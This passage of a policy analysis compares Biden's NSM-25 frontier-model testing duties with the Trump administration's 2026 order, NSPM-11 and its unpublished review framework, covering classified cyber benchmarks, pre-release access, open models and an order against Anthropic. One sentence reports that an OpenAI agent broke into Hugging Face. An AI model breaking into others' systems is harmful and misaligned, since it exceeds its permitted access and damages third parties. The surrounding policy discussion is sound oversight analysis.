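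NSPM-11 gave the NSA's AI Security Center a different job. By 3 October, the defense secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director were to use the centre to develop partnerships with willing companies. The main purpose is to protect American AI from threats such as malicious distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. The partnerships may include:

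- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-teaming exercises
- help with vetting employees
- better security for data centres

Red-teaming comes closest to Biden's tests, but it is optional here and is meant to secure companies' technology. A company could pass because its data centre was well secured, even if its model was very good at attacking other people's data centres. It is unclear whether the partnerships began on time.

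The NSA's director and the director of national intelligence also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. These methods are mostly for checking systems the government uses, which section 3.3 of Biden's memorandum left out. Checking that an army unit's software works under attack, for example, is different from testing before release whether a model could help someone attack the army.

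Agencies may have to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in NSPM-11. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop buying models from a company such as Anthropic for ordinary work but keep a contract to test them.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected to the loss of NSM-25's emphasis on human rights and privacy. It argues that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights but gives agencies little information on how to protect them. Most of this criticism concerns the government's own use of AI. But Biden had also included civil rights and privacy in the institute's testing programme, and neither of Trump's documents assigns comparable testing.

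### The two designs compared

| | NSM-25, October 2024 | Order 14409 and NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | The institute for most unclassified tests, the NSA for classified cyber tests, Energy for nuclear tests | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA for the design; the NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| Risks covered | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological, autonomy and others | Cyber in the order; "national security risks" in the unpublished framework, reportedly |
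| Trigger | The model is at the frontier and its developer agrees | The model passes a classified cyber threshold and its developer agrees |
| Time allowed | No minimum before release; 30 days for the first nuclear evaluation once the model arrives | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Route to the developer | The institute, as primary contact | No single contact |
| Reporting | Results to the institute within 30 days; yearly reports to the President | Assessments to developers and researchers "as appropriate"; no required report to the President on tests |
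| Secrecy | Some tests classified; public instructions with a classified annex | Benchmark and threshold classified; framework unpublished; another classified annex |

Only two of the ten dated taskings in section 3.3 have a recognisable successor. The NSA's classified cyber tests became the classified benchmark, and the institute's tests of unreleased models became the access period, under other agencies and for fewer risks. The other eight have no successor in the public texts:

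- the Energy Department's nuclear testing capability, its first evaluations and its report to the President
- the roadmap and the pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests
- the institute's guidance for developers
- its benchmarks for general capabilities
- its report to the President

The rule that agencies share their test results with the institute within 30 days has no successor either.

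Some of these may survive in secret. Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11 by 3 September, and nobody without a clearance can tell whether it covers nuclear or biological tests. The work can also continue without a presidential instruction. America's AI Action Plan still recommends that the institute evaluate all these weapons risks, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 statement still assigns it cyber, biological and chemical evaluations. But outsiders can no longer check the work against set dates and named duties.

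The choice of trigger matters for models whose main risk is biological. Suppose a new model is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping beginners fix mistakes in virus experiments. It would have qualified for testing as a frontier model under Biden's scheme. Under the text of Trump's order, it would fall below the threshold, and the government would have no claim to the 30 days. The institute could still test the model if the company had signed a separate agreement with it.

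### The August framework

A White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the final version to a larger group of companies, and Fortune reported that those present agreed to it.

The public knows about its contents only from people who were briefed. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described several provisions:

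- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks.
- The government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access in detail.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, instead of a single office.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to share models that were nearly ready for release. Testers are less likely to underestimate a nearly finished model, as they probably did with an unfinished version of o1, but testing so late leaves the developer less time to fix what they find.

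The definition is much vaguer than a measured threshold, because the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a participant who said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know such a model when they were making one. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, similarly said in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) that nobody understood well what would put a model in the "penalty box". Because the test is secret, a developer cannot measure its own model against it and has to ask whether the model meets the definition.

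The September article also reports that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that their models cause before release. This became a pressing problem when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Section 3.3 of Biden's memorandum had no such process either.

Officials did not let companies scan or photograph the document, so even the participants have had to rely partly on memory. Before the briefing, Semafor noted that companies that were not invited might have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the rules. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, the change for the largest developers may be smaller than the two June documents suggest.

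In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). This is a strong argument about the procedure, because a small developer could prepare for a review if it knew whom to contact, how long the review would take and who would see its model. Publishing those details would not reveal any test questions.

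CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the administration had not released the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

### Open and Chinese models

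The August article reports that the framework excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This makes some sense, because much of the scheme concerns who gets a model first, and anybody can have a model once its developer has published the weights.

But a review before release is most useful for open models, because nobody can add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. Biden's scheme covered open models too.

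The administration may have had doubts too. On 5 August, a day after the briefing, Mitchell reported that it was considering extending the framework to open models. There is no public sign that it has done so.

The exclusion matters most for Chinese developers, which publish many of the strongest open models. They would be unlikely to send an unreleased model to the NSA whatever the framework's terms. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the administration turned instead to trade and sanctions measures, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group. The centre notes that the government's complaints concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not open weights as such. Sanctions might slow the next Chinese model, but they don't help a hospital judge whether the current one is safe to use. The public depends for that on the institute's tests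 after release, such as the one it ran on Kimi K3 with its British counterpart.

### The order to suspend access

The strongest known action against a developer that summer took place outside the framework, before officials had finished it. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service did not name the model or explain the legal basis.

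Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) probably describes the same episode. It reported on 18 June that a letter from the previous week had imposed export controls. Mills and Herald Business also describe restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The accounts agree that the government intervened but differ on how far it went. Export controls mainly affect foreign users, while "suspend access" could mean that Americans lost the model too. This is a guess, but Anthropic may have had to cut off more people than the letter covered because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

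The suspension stopped Anthropic from launching new models only briefly, since the company was preparing to release Mythos 5.1 by September. It is unclear when or on what terms the government lifted the restriction.

The warning also took an unusual route. Axios reports that Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department does not directly oversee AI testing. Under NSM-25, which Trump had rescinded days earlier, the institute was the main channel for passing such warnings to a developer. The institute may have been involved, since its director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington at the time, but there is no public evidence that its tests led to the letter.

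This is why critics doubt that the new scheme is really voluntary. In July, Hess (2026) listed the doubt among the unanswered questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, and by October Conner called the scheme a "de facto" licensing system. VandeHei's report in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models supports that description. The order creates no licence, and developers can legally decline a review, though the export controls on Anthropic give them a reason not to.

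### The case for and against the new design

Supporters can argue that Trump focused on the danger that already existed, since Mythos could attack real software, while the evidence on biological weapons was more mixed. A government benchmark is also a check on companies' own claims. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said the frontier labs had good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

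The clearest improvement in the new design is that it also connects testing to repair. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in hospital software. Under NSM-25, the institute would have told the model's developer, who could strengthen the model's safeguards but could not fix the hospital's computers. Under the 2026 order, the software's maker might become a trusted partner, use the model before its release to find the flaws, and distribute a patch through the clearinghouse. This also keeps regulation light. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* describes national cyber director Sean Cairncross's approach as securing AI without writing new rules.

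The Congressional Research Service agrees that early access could reveal problems sooner, but says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if its developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. Gathering details of many unreleased models in federal systems would also give spies an attractive target. Funding is another weakness, since the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury did not specifically ask for funds for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

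The government may also have too few staff. Trump ordered an expansion of cyber hiring through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme launched in December 2025. The programme had hired only ten people in total by June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. If independent assessors had to examine each model, a week of their work would use up almost a quarter of the 30 days. They could instead review the benchmark in advance,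 which would catch many of the same mistakes without delaying any release.

The trusted-partner proposal is easier to adopt and would give NIST a clear role again. Early access to a model like Mythos is valuable because a bank that can fix its software a month before its rivals is safer than they are. Without published criteria, a company that officials turn down cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked political connections.

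Whether the narrower scheme is an improvement depends mostly on whether testing for other risks continues. If the institute and the Energy Department keep testing for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers under their existing arrangements, Trump has added a stronger cyber programme to that work. If that work declines because no president is asking for it, the government has given up broad coverage for deeper testing in cyber alone. The public evidence does not show which is happening.

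### The company pact and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's next two steps relied more on the companies and on officials close to him. Six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that commits them to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

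The accord could complement government testing, because an auditor can examine a company's decision-making throughout the year, while testers see one model for a few weeks. It does not replace testing, since the audits are voluntary. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but there is no sign that it had done so by early December.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He wrote that it would keep America in the lead and "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans" (quoted in ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

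Reports differ on who leads the task force. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) adds Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. The other members Ruberry lists include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks. Neither article mentions the commerce secretary or the institute. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) notes that CISA is missing too, although it helped design the testing framework.

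The task force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, which overlaps with the contact role Biden gave the institute. Trump has not explained what powers the task force will have. Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry, as it did for banks' risk models, and argues that "the risk of not being first is high". The task force will also review existing law and consider what Congress might do. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities.
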